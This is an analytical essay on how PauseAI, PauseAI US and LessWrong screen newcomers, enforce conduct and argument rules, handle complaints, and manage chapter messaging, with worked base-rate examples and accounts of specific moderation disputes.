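The next step is onboarding, when someone talks to the newcomer. In late 2025 PauseAI was still offering everyone a one-to-one call, but it has since advertised for volunteers to host a fortnightly group welcome call, which individual calls may follow. The reason is the time individual calls take. Half-hour calls with 200 applicants a month would take 100 hours, and an onboarding volunteer gives two to five hours a week, so PauseAI would need five to twelve volunteers doing nothing but calls.

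A conversation can reveal that someone wants to smash windows, or thinks PauseAI is a campaign against a local data centre. It is less likely to expose someone who has read the website and knows what to say. Screening also isn't the callers' main job. PauseAI looks for onboarding volunteers who are friendly, understand its mission and connect people well, and doesn't list experience of assessing applicants. An advertised part-time role, digital *Community Manager*, combined increasing activity, welcoming newcomers and moderating discussions. These jobs can conflict, because removing a busy but troublesome member also reduces activity.

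PauseAI adds checks as volunteers take on more responsibility. Those who can see other people's personal data must sign a confidentiality agreement. Under its charter, PauseAI (2026) gives a new local group resources and a place on its website only after the country's chapter lead or the organising director approves it. PauseAI explains that a paid staff member is responsible for each global volunteer team, and that experienced volunteers can be invited to join the Advisory Council, which advises the leadership on strategy. The people making these decisions can consider evidence that wasn't available when a volunteer joined, such as whether the volunteer keeps promises and how they behave when they lose an argument.

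Personal data deserves the most care. PauseBot lets authorised users download a list of everyone on the server and their roles. Someone who wanted to harass AI-risk campaigners would find that list far more useful than a place on a welcome call, so PauseAI can protect its members better by limiting who can download it than by adding questions to the form. Extinction Rebellion applies the same reasoning in *The XR Volunteer Agreement*, which requires a signature from anyone with access to personal data and explains how to check that others have signed.

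PauseAI mentions background checks only when it advises organisers to look up the local requirements for people who work with children. Its rules mostly deal with behaviour after people join, and its code of conduct allows responses up to a permanent ban.

For some tasks, PauseAI can check volunteers' work instead of screening the volunteers. Volunteers can submit a single fix for its website without committing to anything more, and others review their choices. An organiser can likewise read a leaflet before it is printed. This kind of check doesn't work for a live interview, because nobody can take back what the speaker has said.

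### Newcomers with other priorities

Most newcomers who change a group will be pleasant people who care more about something else. One founding director estimates that such people make up about half of PauseAI Australia's recruits. If the same proportion held for all PauseAI applicants, that would be about 1,200 of 2,400 people a year. But the estimate is one director's impression of one chapter, and it predates the surge of September 2026.

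Recruitment could quickly dilute a group's priorities. Suppose 90 of a group's 100 members focus mainly on extinction risk, and the group admits another 100 people, half of whom share that focus. The proportion of members with that focus would fall from 90 to 70 per cent. If the group admitted 300 newcomers in total with the same mix of priorities, the proportion would fall to 60 per cent, and further growth would bring it closer to 50.

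In the first step, though, the number of members focused on extinction has risen from 90 to 140, which gives the group 50 more people who could talk to strangers about it. But if members vote on the next campaign, the founders' view will have a smaller share of the vote than before. PauseAI's paid executive team sets its strategy, so newcomers couldn't simply vote extinction off the agenda, but they could still change what a visitor hears at a local meeting.

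The group could turn away the 50 people with other priorities, which would leave it with 140 extinction-focused members out of 150, or 93 per cent. But it would lose the help of those 50 people, and anyone who badly wanted to join could guess the right answer. Alternatively, it could admit everyone and try to persuade them. To get back to 90 per cent, it would have to win over 40 of the 60 members with other priorities, which a few evening talks are unlikely to do.

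PauseAI US avoids some of this by screening supporters on whether they agree with its demand for a pause. That works as long as nobody offers them something else instead. Someone who wants a pause to protect jobs might be satisfied if the government announced generous support for laid-off workers, but that would do nothing for someone worried about extinction.

### Looking for a dangerous applicant

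Screening for violence is much harder, because dangerous people are so rare. Here is another illustrative calculation, using PauseAI's 2,400 applications a year and invented rates for everything else. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is dangerous. A screen catches 90 per cent of dangerous applicants and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. An average year would look like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless |
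|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.2 | 24 |
| Not flagged | 0.02 | 2,376 |

At this rate, a dangerous person would apply about once every four years. The group would flag about 24 harmless people a year, and fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct.

The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's open server in about two years, and moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous, according to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026). He attended no events, and both PauseAI and Stop AI said he was never a member, as Goldman reported. Because he held no role, even a perfect check on people applying for roles would have missed him, and a real check would almost certainly perform worse than a perfect one.

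At these rates, a group that banned everyone it flagged would expel about 110 harmless people for each dangerous one. Reporting them all to the police would be worse, because officers would soon learn to ignore the reports. But talking to each of the 24 for half an hour would take only 12 hours a year, and the group could keep them away from its membership list in the meantime with almost no downside. If someone makes an explicit threat, though, the group should report it straight away.

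A second check can help a great deal if it uses different evidence. If it is as accurate as the first and their mistakes are unrelated, both checks would flag the same harmless person only about once every four years, and nearly half of the people flagged twice would be dangerous. Two volunteers who read the same angry message are likely to make the same mistake, so a report from someone who has met the applicant would add more than a second reading.

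A surge of applications makes screening harder. If 20,000 people applied in two weeks, the same screen would flag about 200 harmless people and two dangerous ones, and the group would have less time to tell them apart.

The same screen would work much better on a more common problem. Suppose one applicant in 20 intends to break the law on a march that the organisers have promised will be legal. Out of 2,400 applicants, the screen would flag 108 of these 120 people and wrongly flag about 23 others, so more than four in five flags would be correct. These applicants are probably also easier to spot, since people who believe in civil disobedience often argue for it openly. Organisers can ask about civil disobedience on the welcome call, explain the rule, and suggest another group to anyone who won't accept it.

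## Writing and enforcing rules for members and forums

PauseAI lets in almost everyone who applies, so it needs rules for dealing with people who later cause trouble. A group can have rules of conduct, which cover how members treat other people and whether they obey the law, and rules of argument, which cover what counts as a good contribution to a discussion. It can be strict about conduct and relaxed about argument, or the reverse.

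PauseAI is stricter about how its members behave than about how they argue. According to PauseAI's *Values*, anyone who wants a pause can contribute, whatever their reason for worrying about AI. A volunteer can stay after making a muddled argument about data centres, but not after shoving a police officer. LessWrong is much stricter about argument. Its moderators will probably reject a newcomer's polite suggestion that people could just unplug a dangerous AI, because members have answered it many times.

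### PauseAI's rules of conduct

PauseAI's *Protesters Code of Conduct* has eight pledges. PauseAI explains its reasons for only some of them, so the last column of this table is partly inferred.

| Pledge | What protesters promise | What it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Nonviolence | No physical or verbal aggression, and no provoking others | Violence, which PauseAI calls the quickest way to undermine its message |
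| Respect | Courtesy to police, bystanders and other protesters | Film of a protester abusing a passer-by |
| Safety | Following safety procedures and reporting hazards or threats at once | Accidents, and threats that nobody passes on |
| Inclusivity | Welcoming people from other backgrounds and listening to them | Newcomers feeling they have walked into a private club |
| Solidarity | Avoiding acts or statements that could damage the movement's message or reputation | Off-message signs and interviews |
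| Compliance with laws | Obeying the law, and obeying the police unless this conflicts with the protester's rights or safety | Arrests |
| Responsibility | Reporting breaches of the code | Members looking away when a friend breaks a rule |
| Action over doom | Talking about solutions | Despair that puts off possible recruits |

The solidarity pledge partly governs how people argue. PauseAI also says it wants to be open to criticism, including the possibility that it is wrong about how to prevent AI risks. A marcher might think, as Rob Miles did in 2023, that there is a 20 per cent chance a pause would make things worse. If a reporter asked that marcher whether a pause would work, an honest answer might break the pledge. PauseAI could avoid this by adding that marchers may admit their own doubts when asked.

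PauseAI's *Code of Conduct* applies to all its events and online spaces. It prohibits threats, harassment and publishing people's private information. It also prohibits dehumanising jokes, whatever the speaker intended. Members must not pressure anyone to drink or take drugs, and being drunk does not excuse breaking the other rules.

Under PauseAI's rules, an awkward remark isn't automatically a violation, but repeating it after someone has pointed out the problem is. This protects people who are merely clumsy. Arguing with the person who raised the concern is also a violation. That rule spares an offended member from having to win a debate, but it is too strict if the member misheard, so a sensible moderator would let the speaker explain once.

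PauseAI lists seven possible responses to a violation:

- **An informal conversation or reminder** is enough for someone who didn't know the rule.
- **A formal warning** makes it harder to claim ignorance next time.
- **An agreement on behaviour** lets a member stay on conditions, such as keeping out of one chat channel.
- **Removal from an event** deals with a problem that can't wait until the next day.
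- **Temporary suspension** protects other members without making the exclusion permanent.
- **A permanent ban** is for people whom the group can't safely keep.
- **Referral to the authorities** is for matters that a campaign group shouldn't judge by itself.

Organisers choose a response based on how serious the case is, so they could report a grave threat to the police without warning the person first. Milder responses are useful because a volunteer who can only impose permanent bans will often put off acting.

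### Handling a complaint

PauseAI's *Safeguarding Protocol* makes one named person, the safeguarding contact, responsible for every report of harm. Members know whom to tell, and the contact can notice when people in different cities complain about the same person. The contact or a deputy must attend any event that lasts more than a day.

Members under 18 need a parent's written consent to attend events. Adults should avoid being alone with them and may not message or call them privately unless a parent knows. Nobody may use disappearing messages with them. These rules make it harder for an adult to build a secret relationship with a child, and they also protect honest adults from suspicion.

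PauseAI tells chapter leaders who receive a complaint to listen, ask open questions and write down what they heard, ideally within an hour. It tells them not to investigate, because an untrained volunteer who asks leading questions can make a true account less reliable. Leaders are asked to send their notes to the safeguarding contact and delete their own copies, which keeps the details out of folders that other volunteers can read. They are also told not to promise complete secrecy, because the contact may have to call the police.

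Under PauseAI's *Sexual Harassment Policy*, the contact acknowledges a complaint within three working days. Before any formal action, the contact gives the accused person a summary of the allegations and a chance to answer. While the contact looks into the complaint, PauseAI can keep the people involved apart, for instance by changing where they sleep at a conference, without deciding that anyone is at fault. The person who complained can withdraw the complaint, but PauseAI may continue if it thinks others are at risk. PauseAI forbids retaliation and punishes a false report only if the person who made it knew it was false.

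The biggest gap is in how PauseAI handles complaints about the safeguarding contact or a senior leader. PauseAI says an independent route "must always be available", but lists the outside adviser who would provide it as "to be confirmed". Anyone unhappy with the outcome of a harassment complaint is supposed to go to the same adviser. Until PauseAI names someone, a volunteer with a complaint about a leader can only take it to that leader's colleagues. Appointing an adviser would cost little and would help volunteers in the cases where they have the least power.

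Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, runs its online spaces more like a workplace. Its *Online Community Guidelines* ask members to show their name and organisation, keep to the campaign's subject, get permission before forwarding messages outside the group, and not post jokes. PauseAI wants its members to make friends, and a ban on jokes would get in the way. It also runs an open server, where journalists and opponents can read what members post.

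Campaigners who know each other's names and trust that messages will stay private can discuss lobbying more frankly, but a nervous beginner who belongs to no organisation would probably feel more comfortable at PauseAI. Stop Killer Robots lets posts appear immediately and deals with problems afterwards, much as PauseAI's moderators did when they warned the man later accused of attacking Sam Altman's home. The campaign can edit or delete posts and suspend or remove members, but its guidelines don't mention conditions or other intermediate steps.

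### Yudkowsky's two warnings

Rules of argument are harder to enforce fairly, because a moderator may remove a contribution as bad when it only expresses an unwelcome opinion. Yudkowsky wrote an essay about each side of this problem.

In *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism*, Yudkowsky (2009) described how he had seen online forums decline. A forum attracts thoughtful people until somebody joins who writes a lot but understands little. Other members feel obliged to correct the newcomer, who soon dominates the conversation. Then a second such person arrives, and the two start talking to each other. Some of the members with the highest standards then leave because they have better places to go.

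Yudkowsky thought moderators were slow to act against poor comments because they feared becoming censors. He argued that people who learn to value free speech at universities forget that universities keep most of the public out. He also suspected an old human instinct to stop leaders from gaining too much power. He believed that moderators who wait until a case is beyond doubt have waited far too long. He urged LessWrong's members to vote down poor comments, and guessed that when they hesitated to do so, the comment was poor at least nine times in ten.

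Even if he guessed correctly, up to one in ten of those votes would go to a decent comment. That error rate is tolerable for downvotes, which do the writer little harm, but it would be terrible for permanent bans. His evidence also came from his own memory of forums that moderators had failed to protect. Someone who had spent those years on forums with domineering moderators might have drawn the opposite lesson. In *Discourse Norms*, a LessWrong member argued that a space meant for the public needs a higher standard of behaviour from its moderators.

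Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had warned against expelling people too readily. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, used an analogy from physics. When the fastest atoms escape from a trap, the average energy of the remaining atoms falls. Similarly, when the most sceptical members leave a group after a scandal or a failed prediction, the average opinion in the group becomes more extreme. (A commenter on a later post, also called *Evaporative cooling of group beliefs*, pointed out that Russell Hardin had proposed the mechanism earlier.)

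Suppose five members put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, an average of 50. If the member at 10 per cent leaves, the average rises to 60, and the member at 30 per cent now has the lowest estimate. If that member also leaves, the average rises to 70, even though nobody has changed their mind. Yudkowsky expected the remaining members to encourage each other and become even more extreme.

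He had seen something like this on a mailing list where a small faction insulted every libertarian. Most of the libertarians quit and most of the rest stopped posting, so the list's politics moved left. He advised groups to wait to expel anyone until well after it seems justified, because once they expel their oddest member, somebody else becomes the oddest.

The two essays therefore give nearly opposite advice about timing. They are easier to reconcile if moderators act quickly on poor quality and slowly on disagreement. In a footnote to *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, Yudkowsky accepted that a technical mailing list may have to exclude kind but uninformed people. He was more reluctant to expel an articulate troublemaker, because one person who disagrees with everything makes milder disagreement look normal. He added that this theory might not have served him very well in practice.

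### How LessWrong screens newcomers

LessWrong tightened its moderation in 2023, when AI became front-page news. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, published that April, the moderators wrote that many new users seemed more interested in discussing AI than in the forum's standards of reasoning. Traffic had doubled in a year. The moderators began approving newcomers' comments before they appeared, and let people vote only after they had earned a small score from other members' votes.

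The moderators compared the forum to a university, which doesn't admit everyone. They also saw the danger of groupthink and acknowledged that there was "something sketchy about rejecting criticism". One moderator suggested that people whose posts on AI weren't good enough should read for about 16 hours, think for about four, and then write again. The moderator was happy to lose people who seemed confused and wouldn't do that much work.

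In *LW moderation* (2023), a moderator explained that the standard depends on how many people are arriving. A post that would pass in a quiet month might therefore fail in a busy one. This is hard on the writer, but a forum that can teach the basics to ten beginners a week can't teach them to a thousand.

The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, from May 2023, describes a system that is still largely in place. Moderators review everybody's first post or comment before it appears, and expect more of newcomers who write about AI. They prefer writers who know the earlier arguments, though newcomers can ask simple questions in open threads, where the standard is lower. They may warn members who cause problems later, limit how often they can post, or give them a temporary or full ban. *[New] Rejected Content Section* explains that the moderators also publish what they reject, usually with a reason,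 so that anyone can check their judgement.

Chatbots created a new problem by letting newcomers produce long, fluent posts in seconds. The *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (2025) barred first-time writers from including any AI text. Established members could use AI to help write, but had to spend at least a minute on every 50 words. The moderators later admitted that they had enforced the policy fairly consistently on newcomers but "very inconsistently" on everyone else.

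LessWrong's moderators replaced most of their earlier policy on AI-written text in March 2026. Under *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, members must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block. Software now rejects posts that contain too much unlabelled AI text, including posts by established members. The moderators reason that readers want to know what the writer believes, and that a writer can't defend a claim that a chatbot slipped in. A newcomer whose post is mostly labelled AI text will still probably fail the review.

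Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that the rule seemed to cover several of his widely read posts, which he had written with substantial help from AI. He said in practice he would have broken such a rule or published elsewhere. The moderators replied that his posts were fine and that their software had not flagged any of them. By contrast, PauseAI uses AI to translate its website and says it doesn't want "purity spirals" about being against AI.

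### Banning a prolific critic

In 2025 LessWrong banned Said Achmiz, one of its best-known commenters, for three years. Habryka (2025), the forum's head moderator, estimated in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* that he had spent around 100 hours almost every year for seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented.

Habryka was trying to keep LessWrong from becoming either a forum where members sneer at everything and build nothing, or one where they praise each other and never criticise. He named the second kind after the professional network LinkedIn. Many members thought Achmiz's blunt questions protected LessWrong from becoming like LinkedIn, and Habryka agreed that they helped. But he thought the questions also implied that an author who didn't answer deserved to lose respect.

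Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment properly takes about five times as long as writing it. At that rate, ten comments that each took two minutes to write would take an author 100 minutes to answer. He thought some authors gave up and stopped posting. The moderators had already warned Achmiz several times and limited him to three comments per post per week for three months. Authors could also block him from their own posts, but Habryka said Achmiz then called for others to condemn the authors who blocked him.

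Davis (2026) replied in *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* that a forum can't force people to improve their arguments unless commenters are free to point out the flaws in those arguments. Davis, a friend of Achmiz, noticed that in Habryka's summary, the authors who complained didn't say the criticism was mistaken. In one exchange, an author had claimed that a post about yeast would let readers make cider from apples, and Achmiz cited instructions suggesting that simple methods turn out badly. Habryka used the exchange to illustrate a bad pattern without saying whether Achmiz was right about the cider.

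Davis is right that it matters whether an objection is correct. A correct objection can still be exhausting, but a moderator who doesn't check may end up protecting authors from valid criticism. Habryka's side also has a point, since a hundred accurate objections to minor details could drive away someone with an important idea. Neither side counted how many authors Achmiz drove away or helped. The moderators could compare authors who received his comments with authors who wrote similar posts but didn't, and see which group was more likely to post again within six months.

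Habryka considered asking a panel to decide, but thought the panelists would put in little effort and that one person should take responsibility. He told forum members who disagreed that they could complain, try to get him replaced or leave. Leaving is a reasonable option for someone who reads a forum for pleasure but a much worse one for a volunteer harassed by a colleague, so PauseAI needs an independent adviser more than LessWrong needs a panel.

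### Whom strict rules of argument keep out

*Issue with AI alignment* is a newcomer's account of being rejected by LessWrong in August 2023. The moderators reportedly found the first version of a post too simple and a more detailed version too complex, then said they didn't expect to approve any version as a first post. The newcomer tried an open thread instead and was banned. This is one side of the story, and the post may have been poor, but the newcomer left convinced that LessWrong was an echo chamber. *A letter to the editor*, written by a new member in 2026, expresses surprise at how many posts the moderators had rejected.

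Newcomers also have to learn the jargon. The forum's older *Introduction to LessWrong subculture* warned that people who arrived without reading it would probably be "pretty lost". Members expect each other to recognise phrases such as "conservation of expected evidence". The core readings run to more than half a million words, which would take over 33 hours to read at 250 words a minute. For an organiser who volunteers five to ten hours a week for PauseAI US, that would equal three to seven weeks of volunteering. The moderators offer a selection of 50 posts as a starting point.

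LessWrong's moderators recommend the forum to people who are nerdy, pedantic and happy to bet on their beliefs. A forum like that might not interest a retired nurse who can fill a village hall. Members who mostly talk to each other can also forget which words outsiders know, as some signs at the Ban RSI rally suggested.

One argument against loose rules is that they drive experts away. In the discussion of *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, one member wanted newcomers to know most or all of the Sequences and said they would comment more if the standard were higher. The member often didn't reply to posts because they expected to spend the conversation explaining basics. Yudkowsky made a related point in 2007, citing the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists make real progress only once they stop explaining everything to outsiders. A LessWrong moderator added that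 people who want to work on AI governance or build a community also need to understand the field.

This argument is convincing for a research forum but less so for a campaign, which needs a few experts to draft a treaty and many other people to ask for one. Strict rules can also annoy experts, as Nanda's objection showed. Another member in the same discussion had read little of the Sequences at first but still picked up the forum's habits without trouble.

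A movement can avoid much of the conflict by having more than one place to talk. LessWrong can turn the nurse away without much harm if she can quickly find PauseAI's server. The harm is greater where a strict forum is the only way into the movement, or where organisers choose local leaders by how well they argue on it. One member suggested a beginners' section on LessWrong, where people could contribute without the forum appearing to endorse what they wrote.

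### Telling whether enforcement is too weak or too strong

A fall in membership could mean that enforcement is too weak or too strong, so moderators need to know who is leaving. If the most knowledgeable members leave and cite the quality of discussion, enforcement is probably too weak. If most of those who leave disagreed with the majority, it is probably too strong. Habryka asks people who quit LessWrong to announce it. Asking anonymously would also reach those who left because they were afraid to speak.

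A group can also ask its members every year how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, using codes that link each person's answers without revealing names. If the average rises, the linked answers show whether members were persuaded to raise their estimates or people with low estimates left, which Yudkowsky calls evaporative cooling.

Repeated complaints about the same person are a clear sign of weak enforcement, particularly if those who complained stop coming to meetings while that person still attends. LessWrong's moderators told Achmiz that they would ban him if he didn't change, then waited about eight years to do it. Whatever one thinks of the ban, members learn to ignore threats when moderators take that long to carry them out.

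A lack of complaints may mean that members are behaving well, or that they don't trust the person who receives the complaints. An organiser can ask in an anonymous survey whether anyone has seen something they decided not to report, and why.

A forum could use old posts to test how its moderators apply rules of argument. It might take 40 accepted and 40 rejected first posts, remove the names and decisions, and ask experienced members and a few outsiders to sort them again. The moderators are too strict if these readers would accept many of the rejected posts, and too lenient if they would reject many of the accepted ones. The readers should also mark which posts criticise the forum's usual views. Moderators who reject critical posts more often than friendly ones of the same quality are filtering opinions, even if they believe they are only judging the writing.

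## Keeping chapters and spokespeople on one message

An advocacy group can't take back an interview that a volunteer in another country has given in its name, the way a forum moderator can delete a bad post. PauseAI began reorganising in December 2025, partly to deal with this problem. The new controls cover its national chapters fairly well. They have had much less effect on Holly Elmore, the best-known American using the PauseAI name, who runs a separate organisation.

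### From a volunteer network to a federation

Meindertsma started PauseAI on a Discord server, and volunteers then set up groups in their own countries. Under the old arrangement, each national group was responsible for strategy in its own country and usually had its own website, social media accounts and legal entity. About twenty people led the global organisation, and a different subset attended each meeting.

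In September 2025, PauseAI had chapters in 13 countries and just over 600 members. That month it announced a grant from the Future of Life Institute and advertised four paid jobs. Its leadership changed in December. Fournes, who had worked unpaid for two years, mostly on the French chapter, now runs the organisation with an organising director and a communications director. Meindertsma sits on the board, which approves the strategy, annual budget and major structural changes but stays out of daily work.

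Senior volunteers at PauseAI now advise instead of deciding. Its Advisory Council runs on the principle of "disagree and commit", so members can argue against a plan but must respect the executive's decision. Staff record each of their decisions, including who made it, when and why. Chapters have also lost some freedom, since they now adapt a global strategy to local conditions and the executive picks the themes of joint campaigns after consulting them.

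Da Rui and Fournes compare the resulting structure to an octopus, which has most of its neurons in its arms, so each arm can act without waiting for the brain. PauseAI has more control over its chapters than this comparison suggests, because it can dismiss them.

### What each control prevents and what it costs

Every chapter adopts the same core values, mission statement, public positions, messaging guidance and code of conduct. Chapters may add to these but not contradict them, which stops one chapter from demanding a ban on all AI while another asks for a pause. The German chapter, for example, added a call for red lines, a milder demand, while still supporting the pause. A chapter that wanted to replace the pause with something its own parliament might pass would first have to persuade the central organisation.

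Shared wording also has to be stable, because people sign it. In September 2025 PauseAI removed the word "temporary" from its public statement, after some readers took it to mean that researchers would soon work out how to build AI safely. More than 700 people had already signed, so the group offered to remove the signature of anyone who objected to the change.

Founding documents can't do much about omissions, because a speaker who talks only about jobs hasn't contradicted them. PauseAI's core positions mention an existential threat, but a marcher complained that its speaker in London never mentioned extinction, and had noticed the same gap in British campaigns aimed at MPs. An Australian volunteer who read the complaint asked a colleague to raise it at the federation's next meeting, which is probably a better remedy than a stricter document.

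The brand licence is a much more drastic tool, because it lets the centre take away a chapter's name if the chapter drifts off message or outsiders capture it. But using it against a big chapter would lose PauseAI the volunteers and press contacts it was trying to protect, so the licence will probably serve mostly as a threat. That threat may discourage nervous chapter leaders from trying anything new. This is less of a problem if chapters know in advance what would lose them the name, and get a warning first.

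Local groups pass regional press enquiries to their national chapter, which passes important ones to the communications director. This spares a new volunteer from explaining on live radio what PauseAI thinks about an attack on a chief executive's home. It also takes time, and a producer on a deadline may call another group. In the discussion of da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a commenter pointed out a further benefit: politicians knew which leaders of the American civil rights movement to call to find out what it wanted and what would satisfy it. Benjamin Schmidt, who co-leads the German chapter, replied that the chapter's main lobbyist is that contact for German policymakers.

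Approved materials can increase local initiative. One Australian volunteer spent about six hours writing a first email to a politician, then had an apparently miserable meeting with the politician's staff. The chapter now hands out sample emails and can send an experienced volunteer along to meetings. PauseAI also has a rapid-response system, which it had used once by mid-2026, to help volunteers explain the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But central staff can't know what will work everywhere, and some of the best material comes from chapters that tried something first. The French chapter, for example, packaged its campaign around the G7 summit as a kit for others.

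Checking materials also takes someone who knows the subject. In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, Elmore described herself as "a one woman show" on media communications after she had to correct the description of a protest. Volunteers had proofread her texts, but she decided to have her first employee check them all, because someone familiar with the work would catch errors of content.

PauseAI also wants to own the web domains and social media accounts that its chapters use, but in mid-2026 it had not finished taking them over. Until it does, a chapter that loses its licence could keep its followers and web address unless it agreed to hand over the passwords. Central ownership would prevent this, but a chapter that spent years building an audience could then lose it over a single dispute with head office.

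It is too early to say whether these controls work. Da Rui and Fournes admit that chapters delivered the visible successes of early 2026 and had planned most of them before the reorganisation. The old, looser network therefore deserves much of the credit for the London march and the conference at the European Parliament. The case for tighter control is that goodwill can be enough to run a network of 600 members but might not be if membership grows tenfold in a year.

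### PauseAI's list of ways to fail

Da Rui and Fournes published a table of five ways their movement could go wrong, with a warning sign and a remedy for each. In summary:

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy | Can PauseAI recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People think a pause means the West stops and China wins | Others quote PauseAI's materials to support the race | Ask only for a binding treaty; build a presence in Asia | Yes |
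| People see the group as anti-technology | Press coverage calls members Luddites; supporters describe themselves that way | Keep to a positive demand; stay apart from general anti-AI feeling | Yes, slowly |
| Capture or drift | Chapters or messages depart from core values; people join in order to redirect the group | Charter, revocable licence, code of conduct, approved materials, messages checked higher up | Yes, by design |
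| Association with violence | Any faction advocates or uses violence in PauseAI's name or close to it | Argue constantly for nonviolence; publicly cut ties | Only if it acts fast |
| Crowding out better work | Hard to observe; PauseAI competes for the same donors, or its results per dollar get worse | Find new donors; scale back, merge or hand work over | Yes |

The anti-technology label is the easiest to measure. Every few months, two people could separately read 100 articles about PauseAI and mark those that present it as hostile to technology in general. A rise from 20 articles to 35 would probably be real, while a rise from 20 to 25 could easily be chance. An annual survey could ask supporters how they describe themselves. Searching for opponents who quote PauseAI is also simple, but most people who argue that China will win can do so without quoting PauseAI.

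The central organisation could measure drift by taking 50 posts from each chapter and counting how many mention a pause or catastrophic risk. This does not require guessing at members' motives. Identifying people who joined to redirect the group is much harder, because a sincere newcomer who cares mostly about data centres looks the same from outside.

Violence is the least useful warning sign, because by the time a faction uses it, the damage has happened. Open advocacy of violence would come earlier, if moderators see it. PauseAI could track how often moderators issue warnings and how quickly they follow up, though few warnings might mean either a peaceful server or inattentive moderators.

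Crowding out is nearly impossible to observe directly, as da Rui and Fournes admit, but PauseAI could at least ask every large donor where the money would otherwise have gone. PauseAI has more reason to worry if a donor names another AI safety group than if the donor names an unrelated charity.

The table doesn't cover cases where a leader causes the problem. Its remedies for drift are meant for a chapter that has gone off message and that the centre can correct.

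### A leader whose voice is the brand

Elmore has become known for criticising people as well as companies. In November 2025 Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who had worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, announced that he was joining Anthropic. He explained at length why he was doing so despite believing there was a significant probability that companies like Anthropic would destroy humanity's future. Elmore replied "Sellout" and called the explanation "grade A cope". The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some sympathy for Carlsmith and found her reply clarifying, because it made the interviewer question whether that sympathy was too generous.

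She explained her reasons to Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom "Enablers" Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, a 2026 episode of the interview show Doom Debates. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she said. In her view, the company's safety staff want to reach superintelligence safely, without asking whether everyone else wants to go there. She compared AI development to a speeding train with no brakes and said she doesn't trust people who are reluctant to stop it. Shapira, a member of PauseAI US, agreed with much of this but objected to her guesses about what people are thinking.

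Elmore wrote that her tweets "do represent the worldview PauseAI US is trying to evince". The LessWrong discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes her as writing in the same post, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." She added that there is no right way to deliver this criticism, because its targets don't want to hear that they are doing wrong.

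Dave Kasten, who works on AI safety, made the most detailed complaint, in the comments on da Rui and Fournes's appeal. He said Elmore had repeatedly attacked him for going to a conference that Anthropic employees also attended, likened him to a supporter of slavery and speculated about his motives. He quoted her promises to "continue to berate" people and to be "merciless". He said she had also attacked staff at ARI, a group that lobbies Congress on AI safety, and that both PauseAI organisations had refused when he asked them to object. Even so, he had told some people that giving to PauseAI US made sense given their values.

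Elmore's side of the quarrel has some support. Another commenter looked up the Kasten tweet that Elmore had answered and also read it as friendly to the AI companies, though Kasten says it was a joke. The tweet may excuse Elmore's first reply, but it doesn't explain the comparison with slavery.

A potential donor liked much of Elmore's Twitter feed and thought it useful for somebody to confront people with the idea that they are complicit. Alvaro Cuba, the development director of PauseAI US, agreed and added that people who join AI companies otherwise get mostly "unadulterated praise" on Twitter. An employee of the group said its top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional staff in their home districts, not the posts. The employee also extended the moral criticism to the companies' sales and design teams, arguing that they could all find work elsewhere.

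In a more general defence on LessWrong, Shapira argued that if superintelligence is likely to kill everyone soon, anyone who knowingly helps to build it seems to deserve harsh moral judgement. He added that when Elmore goes further than anyone else, others find it easier to speak bluntly, which is the radical flank argument again. A critic replied that abrasive condemnation hadn't seemed to work well for animal advocates. The critic summarised Elmore's own reasons for using it as the emergency, the ease of ignoring polite criticism, the chance that an angry confrontation starts someone rethinking, and the donations and recruits that public callouts bring in.

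PauseAI US could check the last of these by comparing donations and sign-ups in the weeks after a callout with those in other weeks. It would also need to count the people who stop working with it, though they are less likely to fill in a form.

The defence works better for some posts than for others. Anyone can assess the claim that Carlsmith shouldn't have taken the job, because he published his reasons. In the Doom Debates episode, Elmore also called Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, one of the most "egocentric and hubristic people ever". Listeners can't check that, and the case for a pause doesn't depend on it.

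There is also a practical drawback. Elmore moved from San Francisco to Washington because she thinks elected governments have to solve the problem, and her group now spends more of its effort on Congress than on protests at company offices. That plan depends little on Anthropic's goodwill but a good deal on the goodwill of other people who lobby Congress for AI safety.

### Two organisations with one name

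PauseAI US has been its own California nonprofit since January 2024, according to PauseAI's legal page. But in late 2025 PauseAI still listed Elmore in its leadership team and described PauseAI US as part of its network. In early 2026 it listed her under national chapters. By mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes were calling her group "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". This was legally correct, but it could have confused someone who had read the website a few months earlier. Kasten asked for a fuller history of the two groups, and PauseAI's side said that Fournes would answer after his holiday.

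Around September 2026, PauseAI announced that it "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The LessWrong discussion quotes its explanation: "We endorse pointing out harmful actions. But we condemn attacks on people's character." PauseAI linked this rule to its commitment to nonviolence. It also argued that the AI safety community was starting to change its mind about a pause, and that campaigners should make that shift easy. It said it looked forward to working with supporters in the United States.

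Several people who disliked Elmore's posts thought this was a bad reason. One called it "absurd" to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence. People have to judge whether company leaders are trustworthy, partly by what those leaders have done. Someone else suggested a better rule, that an organisation should stick to what it can verify, such as a company abandoning a promise, and leave individuals to draw conclusions about character in their own names. PauseAI could apply that rule without deciding what counts as an attack. Elmore couldn't easily use it, because she has said her posts speak for her organisation.

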